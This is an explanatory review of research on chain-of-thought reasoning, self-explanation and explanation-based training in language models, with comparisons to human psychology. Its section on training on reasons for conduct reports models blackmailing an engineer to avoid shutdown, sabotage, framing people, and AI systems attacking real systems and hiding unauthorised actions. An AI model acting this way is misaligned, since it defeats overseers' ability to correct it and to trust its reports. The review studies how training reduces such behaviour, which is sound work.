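In the water task, models saw a picture of two glasses and chose how full the second should be for both to spill at the same angle. Scores ranged from 35% to 42% with direct answers and from 31% to 40% with a chain of thought, and none of the differences was reliable. People do better on this kind of problem when they imagine tilting the glass. Because models have never tilted a glass, their direct answers don't draw on imagined movement as people's can, and there may have been no better method for a chain of thought to disrupt.

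The apartment task gave a model 80 statements about each of four apartments. People may struggle to remember that much information, but the statements stayed in the model's context. A chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the best two apartments were. GPT-4o gained 7 points when the best apartment was clearly better and otherwise hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with a chain of thought, mainly because it often failed to give any answer after reasoning.

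This task was also quite unlike the human one. The correct apartment was the one whose features had the highest average rating, so a model could find it by adding up numbers, which is easier with written steps.

### Is it the same harm as in people?

The most quoted result in the paper is a 36-point drop on the grammars, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. Reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because these are different models and Liu and colleagues had no way to turn off o1-preview's reasoning. But they also gave GPT-4o a chain of thought on 440 questions where it scored 94.0% answering directly, and its score fell to 62.5%. Most of the drop therefore appears within a single model, which makes the finding much more secure.

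Chain of thought does hurt these models, but the cause is less certain. In an easier version of the face task, the five faces had different descriptions, so words such as "red hair" should have been enough to rule some of them out. If chain of thought hurts because words can't capture what distinguishes the faces, it should have hurt less here. Instead, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, a larger drop than in the original task. This version had only 100 problems, but the result suggests that GPT-4o had a more general difficulty with reasoning about pictures.

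The vehicle task raises a similar puzzle. In one variation, each number plate had a 0 for one kind of vehicle and a 1 for the other. A learner looking for the broadest pattern should favor this rule because it covers every case, and people who explained the robots were more likely to find such a rule. GPT-4o usually found it within two passes when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it failed to get all ten vehicles right within seven passes in 29 of 30 runs.

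Perhaps its background knowledge interfered. Williams and colleagues had given the two kinds of vehicle the meaningless names "Dax" and "Kez", but the models had to sort them into "Class A" and "Class B". In one published example, GPT-4o discussed whether Class A meant heavy commercial vehicles. A chain of thought lets a model bring in knowledge like this even when it is irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues also changed when the explaining happened. People explained each vehicle after learning its label, but the models reasoned before guessing. The researchers regard the two as roughly equivalent, because a model could reason about earlier feedback while making its next guess. But explaining a known label is studying, while reasoning before a guess is problem solving, so the experiment is better evidence about chains of thought than about self-explanation.

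Better instructions removed the harm. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to concentrate on the number plate, it learned all the labels in only 11 of 30 chain-of-thought runs. When they also told it to check whether it had seen the same plate before, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 runs, as it did with direct answers. The labels were already in its context, so it could reason to the right answer once it was told where to look. But this hint nearly gives the solution away, and a user who could write it would have little need for the model's help.

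The first part of the test has problems too, because some of the human effects are in doubt. The finding that people choose apartments better when distracted failed to replicate, so thinking may not hurt people on that task. The evidence that stating rules hurts people on artificial grammars comes from small studies with mixed results, yet the models' performance dropped a lot there. The human effect for faces is well supported, but mainly when people describe the face after a delay, whereas the models had the face in their input the whole time.

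### Did psychology pick out unusual tasks?

Even if the causes differ, psychology could still help predict where chains of thought fail. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared their results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chains of thought from Sprague and others' review. Their own six tasks gave 50 comparisons, one for each model on each version of a task. They drew 50 of the earlier comparisons at random, calculated the average change in accuracy, and repeated this 100,000 times. No sample had an average as unfavourable to chains of thought as their own 50 comparisons, and chains of thought lowered accuracy as often in only 11 samples.

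This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the method treats the 50 comparisons as independent when they come from only six tasks. An unusual task will tend to be unusual for every model. The earlier comparisons also include many mathematics problems, where chains of thought help a lot, so they set a high baseline.

The average harm was tiny. The 47 differences outside the vehicle task, for which the paper shows accuracy only in a graph, average to a drop of about 0.3 percentage points. Without Llama's three apartment scores, the average becomes a gain of about 2 points. The random samples did better than this because chains of thought usually help.

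The resampling test supports the modest claim that tasks chosen from this part of psychology benefit less than usual from a chain of thought. It is less clear whether the second part of the test can separate harmful from harmless cases. Liu and colleagues give sensible reasons, but it would be easy to find a relevant difference between people and models after seeing the results. They acknowledge that changes to the tasks might also explain why three of them showed no consistent harm. A stronger test would be to predict the outcome on new tasks before running them.

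### Newer models on related tasks

Reasoning models have improved a lot since o1-preview, so results from 2024 may no longer apply. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models a task similar to the artificial grammars. The models had to work out the rules of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack from short records of play, in which some rules were normal and others were invented. In chess, for example, a piece might move in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

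Most models got more than 90% of the normal rules right. On one special chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o scored 55–65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%. The gaps were similar in the other games.

The comparison between models is unfair, though. The reasoning models included a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is far smaller than the DeepSeek-V3 model it was compared with, and Grok-3-Mini, another small model. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer, including its own, matched the true rule.

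Two people read the failed reasoning and sorted the errors. Overgeneralization accounted for 10–29% of the errors, depending on the game and the model. The most common error, at 40–61%, was doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as treating the suits of playing cards as numbers. People who explain too eagerly don't usually make this mistake. Models may pick it up from training that relies heavily on mathematics problems.

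Jin and colleagues also offer a simple formula for how a bad step can make later ones worse:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model changes its answer after a step, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the remaining error. Suppose γ is 0.5 and there is no noise. If α is 0.5, each step removes a quarter of the error, and 24% is left after five steps. If α is −0.5, because the model has generated a misleading question for itself, the error triples in five steps. The formula shows how errors could build up, but Jin and colleagues did not measure these values in real models.

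Guidance helped here, as it did with the vehicles. The researchers told the reasoning models to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and then check them. They also provided worked examples without arithmetic and limited the models' reasoning to 1,000 tokens. With these changes, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones in most of the games. This suggests that the problem was more how the models reasoned than that they reasoned at all.

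Turning reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this on tasks about the letters in a word, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B sometimes scored higher with reasoning off, while Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way. Both models were already near the maximum score on several tasks, so reasoning had little room to help. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on four of six question sets but worse on LogiQA2. The paper attributes this to LogiQA2 rewarding pattern recognition, but that is debatable because LogiQA2 consists of logic questions from exams.

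Another experiment comes closer to the idea of knowing a pattern without being able to state it. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested whether models could pick up rules from pairs of items, such as "if the first item leads to the second, the second leads back to the first." GPT-4o's next-token probabilities pointed to the right answer 21.4% of the time, but its answers after written reasoning were right 9.0% of the time. Guessing would give about 6%. The paper calls this result suggestive because the experiment used one prompt and small samples. GPT-4o is also an old model.

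*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models failed more often on questions about what other people think when their reasoning was longer. Harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the mistakes. But limiting the number of tokens also improved results, which is better evidence that the models sometimes reasoned too much. Together, these studies show that reasoning still hurts some newer models on some tasks, but not that it hurts on most tasks that people do intuitively.

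### When the answer follows the words

The best evidence on how a description can do harm comes from simple questions about pictures, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested 15 open models and six leading commercial ones on questions about where things are. On the main set of questions, a short chain of thought significantly lowered accuracy in six of the eight open models tested.

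Zhang first ruled out some simpler explanations. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, set apart from the answer, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than a point. The harm therefore came from what the models wrote, not from the length of the text or from losing track of the picture.

On three sets of pictures of overlapping shapes, seven of the open models went from a right answer to a wrong one a total of 3,014 times when they used a chain of thought. In 57% of these cases, the model's description ended by putting the objects in the wrong order. In another 24%, the description was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a model might write that F is in front of K and then answer "no" when asked whether K is behind F. In the rest, the model never stated a clear relation.

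Once a model had written a description, it largely stopped using the picture. Zhang showed this by mirroring photographs in which one object was to the left of another, which reverses the correct answer. When models answered directly, mirroring changed their answers by an average of 69.6 points on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture. When Zhang kept a model's description of the original photograph but mirrored the photograph itself, the effect fell to 3.4 points. The models never used the picture to correct any of the 125 false descriptions in this test.

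In three models, Zhang could read the true order from the internal state with about 90% accuracy at the point where the model was writing the relation, even when it wrote the wrong one. This resembles one of the first explanations of verbal overshadowing, that the memory of the face survives but the witness relies on the description instead. The models' case is more extreme because they still had the picture and could have checked it.

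The written description can also help. When answering directly, many of the open models assumed that whichever object was lower in the picture was closer. Writing weakened this assumption in all 13 models where Zhang measured it. Some models gained when the assumption was misleading, including InternVL3.5-38B (11.6 points) and two reasoning models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL (5.7 points) and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (8.2 points). But Qwen3-VL-32B lost 6 points despite its size. A chain of thought helped when a model's description was more accurate than its direct answer, and hurt when the description was less accurate.

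This explains the results better than a general rule that words hurt performance on visual tasks. It also suggests why Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 3 points on the face task while other models lost more than 10. Claude might have described the faces more accurately, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

A visible chain of thought did not significantly hurt any of the six commercial models on a hard set of overlapping shapes, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better with one. The comparison is imperfect because these models often use hidden reasoning before giving a "direct" answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also showed no harm when Zhang used their lowest reasoning settings for the direct answers. However, hidden reasoning made Qwen3.8-Max a little worse at telling which shape was in front, so at least one recent model still has the problem.

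Zhang then gave each commercial model a description it had written of one picture, along with a different picture that showed the shapes in the opposite order. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon mostly followed the new picture, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 mostly followed the old description. But Zhang had turned reasoning off for the last three, and Claude and GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned again before answering. More reasoning may therefore let a model recheck the picture. Even so, Claude seemed better at detecting a changed picture than at correcting a description that was wrong from the start.

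Models can favour text over pictures even when somebody else wrote the text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, asked six models to estimate the position of a mark on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that slightly disagreed with it. The sentence gave a range, and the models answered with its midpoint 39–78% of the time. They gave the picture more weight when it was clearer, but less than they should have. A model's reliance on its own description may be part of this wider tendency.

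### Models that can draw what they can't describe

A chain of thought can use only what the model puts into words, and some models draw things better than they describe them. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings got about 6% of the details wrong and the descriptions about 45%. For the second Harry Potter film, the model drew the poster almost perfectly but wrote that Harry was holding a wand, when he holds a sword.

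The 45% probably exaggerates how bad the descriptions were overall, because the list of details to check included things the model had already invented, such as extra characters, and all of these major inventions came from the descriptions. But drawing still did much better on smaller details, where the descriptions contained about five times as many mistakes.

Aerni and colleagues think the training data is a likely cause, since websites more often follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of the poster. Because outsiders can't examine ChatGPT-5 closely, the researchers also trained two small open models on 600 invented people, changing only the part of the network that handles language. The models learned to draw each person's face accurately from a name. But when asked for someone's eye colour or hairstyle, they did little better than guessing, even with a list of answers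 to choose from.

Aerni and colleagues compare this to verbal overshadowing, in which a witness who describes a robber may become worse at recognising him. But these models were bad at describing from the start, and nobody tested whether describing made their drawings worse. The result is closer to that of the water glasses task, where people could show with their hands what they got wrong in words. Aerni and colleagues suggest letting models draw as part of their reasoning. That could help with problems like these, since the picture would give the model access to details it can't state.

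### When losing an automatic pattern is welcome

Relying less on automatic patterns seems to hurt models on artificial grammar tasks, but some of the patterns that models pick up from text are stereotypes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, predicted that reasoning would weaken those stereotypes. This was a good test of the psychological approach because they used an account of why reasoning hurts on grammars to predict something new.

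Models received a list of words about careers and families and had to match each word with a name such as "Ben" or "Julia". A model scores 1 if it gives every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, and 0 if it splits both kinds of words evenly between the two names. Similar tests covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Models compared | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
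|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI result again comes from comparing two different models. The Claude result is more convincing because Apsel and Jones turned reasoning on and off in the same model. They made the same comparison with Gemini, and its bias hardly changed.

To test whether reasoning weakens automatic associations in general, Apsel and Jones used words that have nothing to do with social groups. For example, "cause" often appears near negative words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" often appears near positive words like "peace" and "health". People and models rate such words as roughly neutral but still associate them with good or bad things. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models.

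The prediction therefore held for stereotypes in some models but failed for other associations. Apsel and Jones think this is most likely because developers train models to avoid social bias, and reasoning gives the models more chance to apply that training. For instance, a model might identify a list of names and careers as a test for sexism and divide the words evenly, but it would have no such reason to do this with "cause" and "restore". This explanation would also account for why models from different companies behaved differently.

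A lower score on this test may not mean fairer behaviour elsewhere. A model that divides the words evenly could still favour one group when it recommends people for jobs. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on more direct measures. A developer would therefore need to test the model on the decisions it will be used for before relying on reasoning to make them fairer.

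## Can a model learn lastingly from explanations, as students do?

Developers can train a model on explanations, which changes its weights and therefore what it can do later. This is closer to the self-explanation effect in students than a chain of thought is, because a chain of thought normally helps with only one answer.

Models can learn lastingly from explanations, and in some experiments they learned things that they failed to learn from answers alone. But in many of these experiments, the model did not produce the explanations itself.

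### Learning from a single cup

In the 1980s, researchers wrote programs that could learn a general rule from one example by explaining it. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli set out the method in 1986 and used cups as one illustration. The program starts with the rule that a cup is stable, easy to lift and able to hold liquid. It also starts with rules that things with flat bottoms are stable, light things with handles are easy to lift, and things with an upward-facing hollow can hold liquid.

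The program then gets a description of one cup, including its colour and owner. It proves from its rules that the object is a cup and checks which facts the proof needed. The proof uses the handle, weight, flat bottom and hollow, but not the colour or owner. The program therefore stores a new rule that any light object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-facing hollow is a cup. A program that only compared examples would need cups of several colours to find out that colour doesn't matter.

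This method, called explanation-based learning, lets the program recognise cups faster but teaches it nothing it couldn't have worked out before, because the new rule already followed from the old ones. Someone also has to write correct rules for the program to start with. Cascade, the program that simulated the physics students, built on the method and added loose rules so that it could learn physics its programmers hadn't given it.

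### Agents that predict explanations

A neural network can learn from an outside explanation which features matter, though it has no written rules from which to prove that colour is irrelevant. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this on reinforcement learning agents in a simulated room. The room contained four objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple. The four objects' other features came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent had to compare all four to find the unique one.

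During training, a program wrote short explanations. Before the agent chose, the program described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and after the choice it explained what made the choice right or wrong. The agent had to predict these explanations as an extra task, and nobody told it how to use them. It got no explanations in the tests.

Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time in both a flat and a three-dimensional world. Agents trained without explanations learned part of the task in the flat world and did little better than chance in the three-dimensional one. In the flat world they relied on position and colour, which are easy for a network to pick up, and generally did not learn to use shape or texture.

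This was not simply because the other agents had less to learn from. In the flat world, all the agents also had to reproduce the images they saw. Those images contain far more information than a short sentence, but reproducing them did not make up for the lack of explanations.

Explanations also affected which rule an agent learned when several worked equally well. In another experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, and all agents were rewarded in the same way. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so an agent's choice showed which feature it was using. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Those whose explanations mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and the same was true for colour and texture.

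In a harder version of the task, agents whose training included explanations learned to experiment, and the others did not. Only one kind of feature counted in each episode, and the agent had three trials to find out which. In each trial, it could change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. In a fourth trial, it could not change the objects, and the reward for a correct choice was ten times as large.

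Lampinen and colleagues also found that giving agents the explanations to read worked less well than having them predict the explanations. This resembles the finding that people learn somewhat more from producing an explanation than from receiving one. But the agents were learning to predict sentences generated by a program with full access to the answer. This is similar to a pupil reciting a teacher's explanation, which is not self-explanation. The experiments were also small, with three to five training runs for each condition.

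### Training on written steps

Language models can learn from written steps too. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on individual facts about each of 1,000 invented entities, such as people with different heights. The models also practised questions that combined facts about 90% of the entities, and were tested on the same kinds of question about the other 10%.

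One model practised with answers only. Another of the same size practised with the steps written out before each answer, and wrote steps in the test as well. Both answered perfectly for the entities they had practised on. For the others, the results were very different:

| Question | Trained on answers only | Trained on steps and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these three people is tallest? | 91% | 96% |
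| Put these three people in order of height | 18% | 92% |
| In which city is Alice's employer based? | 0% | 100% |
| Who has this value for both of these attributes? | 0% | 1% |

The sorting scores include credit for a partly correct order. The employer question requires two facts in sequence, and the model without steps failed completely even though it had learned both facts. On the last question, the model wrote the correct steps 93% of the time but almost never found the right person. Finding everyone with a given value is more work than looking up one person's height, and the steps did not break that work down enough.

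The transfer in these results is impressive, but it's unclear how much of it came from training, because the model could also write out steps during the test, and a chain of thought helps with the problem at hand. A better test of lasting learning would train a model on steps and then make it answer directly. Lampinen and colleagues came closer to this, since their agents didn't have to use their explanations to choose an object.

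### Training on the model's own reasoning

A program can write the steps for simple questions about invented people, but good solutions to hard mathematics problems are expensive. In 2022, Zelikman and others published a method by which a model produces its own. They called it STaR, for "self-taught reasoner", and it works like this:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a set.
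2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer and writes new reasoning that leads to it.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the reasoning they have kept, and repeat the process.

The reinforcement learning now used to train reasoning models usually follows a similar loop without the third step, so it has trouble with questions the model never gets right. A common version, called GRPO, has the model attempt a question several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts score above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model gets no indication of which way to change.

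In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such training therefore mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their solution resembles the third step of STaR, though they say they thought of it independently. They give the model a question with its correct answer, have it explain how to reach that answer, and use the explanation as an example of good reasoning in reinforcement learning.

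This is self-explanation in much the same sense as in the human studies, because the learner is given something it can assume is correct and supplies the missing reasons. But a worked example shows the steps as well as the result. These models are given only the result, so they are more like a student who looks up the answer at the back of the book and tries to work out how to reach it.

### What makes an explanation useful for training?

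Zhou and colleagues give two conditions. As before, call the question Q and the reasoning R, and let A be the correct answer. The chance that the model answers correctly is the sum over everything it might write first:

P(A | Q) = sum over all R of P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

One condition is that the explanation makes the correct answer more likely than the model's other reasoning does. If one line of reasoning, R₁, leads to the correct answer more often than another, R₂, writing R₁ more often and R₂ less often will raise the total probability of a correct answer.

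The other condition is that the model should already be fairly likely to write the explanation. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on very unlikely text does little to change what the model usually writes. Their proof depends on simplifying assumptions, but the idea is intuitive, since a student may also get little from a solution whose style is too unfamiliar to connect to their own attempts.

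Expert solutions usually lead to the right answer, but the model would seldom write anything like them. The model's failed attempts are in its own style but don't lead to the right answer. An explanation that the model writes after seeing the answer stays close to that style and is more likely than a failed attempt to lead to the answer.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of 9!/8!, where 9! means 9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1. The expert solution writes out both products and cancels the common factors in a single line, leaving out the reasons, as the physics textbook did. The model's explanation defines the symbol, states that 9! is 9 × 8!, and then divides.

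A small calculation shows why seeing the answer should help. Suppose a model writes good reasoning 20% of the time and poor reasoning the rest of the time. Good reasoning leads to the right answer in 80% of cases, and poor reasoning in 5%. The model's overall success rate is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, or 20%. Good reasoning accounts for 0.16 of that 0.2, so it makes up 80% of the attempts that ended in the right answer. Reasoning drawn from those attempts would lead to the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 65% of the time, instead of 20%.

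Zhou and colleagues prove that this change is never for the worse on average. But in the proof, they treat an explanation written after seeing the answer as if it came from the model's successful attempts. A real model with the answer in its prompt might write something quite different.

### Results on hard problems

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on a set of competition mathematics problems and tested it on new ones. This table shows the share of problems that it solved at each level of difficulty. A problem counts as solved if any of the attempts is right:

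| Training | Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the model's own explanations | 4 | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO alone | 4 | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| No extra training | 128 | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

The explanations helped most on the hardest problems, which the model rarely solved by itself. With four attempts, the model trained on its explanations solved more than twice as many level 5 problems as the untrained model did with 128 attempts. The training therefore seems to have enabled it to solve problems it could hardly ever solve before. It did not see the answers during the test, so it had learned from the explanations and was not just getting help with the problem at hand.

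The researchers also tried another training method, in which the model learns to prefer one solution over another, with either its own explanation or an expert's as the preferred one. They compared the two options using two models, two sets of problems, and explanations written either once at the start or afresh during training. The model's own explanations gave better results in seven of the eight comparisons, by about 7 to 11 percentage points. In the remaining comparison, a Llama model solved 53.6% of the competition problems after training on expert solutions and 50.2% after training on its own explanations.

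These results are good evidence that small models can learn from explaining known answers in mathematics. It is less clear how much a leading model would gain, since it can already solve nearly all problems of this kind and so produces plenty of correct attempts to learn from. The method would matter more on problems at the limit of what it can do.

### Right answer, wrong reason

A correct final answer is some evidence of sound reasoning when a model solves a problem without help, but not when the model has been told the answer, because it can then write that answer after any reasoning. Cascade kept a guess only if it could use the guess to derive the whole printed line. ExPO has no such test, so training could teach the model a plausible mistake.

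One explanation that Zhou and colleagues publish, for a puzzle about coloured cards, shows how this might happen. It starts with some correct steps and ends by saying that the answer is based on conditional probability. This is true, but it would be equally true of many other problems and answers.

GPT-4o judged that the explanations usually contained more correct steps than the model's ordinary attempts. This is encouraging, though an explanation can be better than a failed attempt and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues also point out that, besides imitating its explanations, the model keeps trying problems by itself and is rewarded for correct answers, and that developers can give the explanations less weight as training goes on.

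This should remove bad reasoning that leads to wrong answers on other problems. It won't remove invalid reasoning that tends to reach the right answer, because the rewards depend only on the answer. A student who knows the answer can also fudge a step to reach it.

### Does it matter who writes the explanation?

Developers can also put explained examples in a prompt without training the model. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another language model. They tested four models on six sets of questions and chose examples that each model had previously got wrong.

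When the model had to choose among given answers or labels, adding explanations often improved its accuracy. Explanations from another language model often helped a lot and worked about as well as those from people. The benefit of a model's own explanations depended more on which ones the researchers included. On mathematics problems, the results varied with the model and the source of the explanations.

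The model's explanations were also more useful on average when it explained the correct answer than when it explained its own wrong one. Much the same was true of children, who benefited more from explaining correct answers than from explaining their own reasoning. When Dhaini and colleagues attached explanations to the wrong examples, the models still benefited to some extent, so part of the benefit may come from having any explanation in the prompt. But explanations that matched their examples helped more.

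The experiments in this area differ a lot in who did the explaining and in how long the effect could last:

| Method | Who writes the explanations | What the writer has | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues' agents | A program | The correct choice and the reason for it | After training |
| Pengmei and colleagues' models | A program | All the facts and the answer | After training |
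| STaR | The model | The question, and the answer if it failed at first | After training |
| ExPO | The model | The question and the answer | After training |
| Examples in a prompt | People, the model or another model | The question and, in the main tests, the answer | While the examples are in the context |

Only explanations that a model writes for itself can count as self-explanation, and some of those just restate the answer. When ExPO trained models on explanations, a model's own usually worked better than an expert's. When Dhaini and colleagues put explanations in prompts, another model's were often at least as good as the model's own. Training may favour the model's own explanations because it works best on text the model might have written anyway, whereas an explanation in a prompt only has to be useful to read. But Dhaini and colleagues asked the model itself for a series of steps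 and the other model for a concise explanation, so the form of the explanations could also account for the difference.

If people learn more from their own explanations, it is probably because they have to find the gaps in their knowledge before they can fill them.

### Training on reasons for conduct

Developers can also teach models how to behave by training them on examples alone or on examples with reasons. In 2025, Anthropic found that many models sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to prevent this in Claude Sonnet 4, a model from that time.

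The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong. This had surprisingly little effect. They then gave the model extra instructions when generating responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The model behaved well in all of these examples too, but it more often discussed its values and explained its decision.

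| Training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with better reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the model was trained on examples of advising users who faced ethical problems, but in the test it had to act itself. Practice in explaining what somebody else should do changed the model's own behaviour. This training needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas, and the model also behaved better on a broader assessment. Training directly on the dilemmas lowered the rate of harmful behaviour in similar tests but did not improve behaviour on separate audits.

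The number of examples does not explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut the sets to the same size. It is less certain that the reasons were responsible, because the extra instructions asked for honesty and deference to people, which could have changed other things about the responses. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The first drafts also gave thoughtful advice, so a response must contain good reasons, not just any reasons.

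Claude wrote the text of these explanations, but people chose the principles and told it how to improve its answers. This is similar to a student writing an essay with the marking scheme open.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

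OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results from training on documents about AI behaviour. Documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations like those described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it is hard to say why one found a lasting effect and the other didn't.

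Anthropic's researchers are also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

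This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons can transfer better than examples. Their tests mostly covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, and they acknowledge that the tests could miss other situations in which Claude would do harm. They also worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and have no systematic evidence on whether the methods work as well in larger ones.

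## Do explanations report how the answer was reached?

An explanation can help the person who gives it and still be wrong about how they got their answer. Suppose a student copies an answer from a friend, and the teacher asks her to explain it. She may work out a correct proof and learn a lot from it, but that isn't how she got the answer. Another student might accurately say that he guessed, but learn nothing from saying so.

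Higher scores can't show that explanations are faithful, because rows of dots also raise some models' scores and don't explain anything. Faithfulness has to be tested separately. It matters most when someone uses an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer, as a doctor might with a model's reasons for a diagnosis.

### The reasons people give for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

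Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering what did. People might say they preferred some stockings for their fine weave rather than their place on the table, because the weave sounds like a better reason.

If people infer the reasons for their judgments rather than observe them, then people who never made the judgment should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having people read a long job application and rate the applicant. Some details varied between readers, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them, while other people, who had seen only a brief summary of each detail, guessed its influence. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were accurate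 about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence. But the readers' reports had almost no relation to the real effects on how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed.

This suggests that even an accurate report may come from general knowledge rather than from looking inward. But the correlations rest on only five details, and critics who reanalysed the data found signs that the readers knew something about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

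Another objection is that people report their current thoughts more accurately than the causes of their behaviour. Ericsson and Simon's case for thinking aloud depends on this difference. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 can report the intermediate result "144" without knowing how the mind multiplies. A shopper would have to know what she would have chosen with the stockings in a different order to know whether position affected her choice, and she may not be able to tell that from her thoughts at the time. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the experiment are mistaken about what introspection should be expected to reveal.

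Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, point out that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's famous article. In their own "choice blindness" experiments, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly hands them the other photograph. Many don't notice, and they explain why they chose the face they had rejected. If someone mentions earrings that only the rejected face has, the earrings can't have caused the original choice.

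### Why invented reasons can be useful

The child who said there might be spiders in a shoe may only have been copying a parent, but the invented reason could still be true.

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defines rationalization as acting first, then inventing beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopting them. Cushman proposes that people do this because much of their behavior comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which often contain useful information from evolution, experience and culture. Inventing a reason turns that information into a belief that people can reason with.

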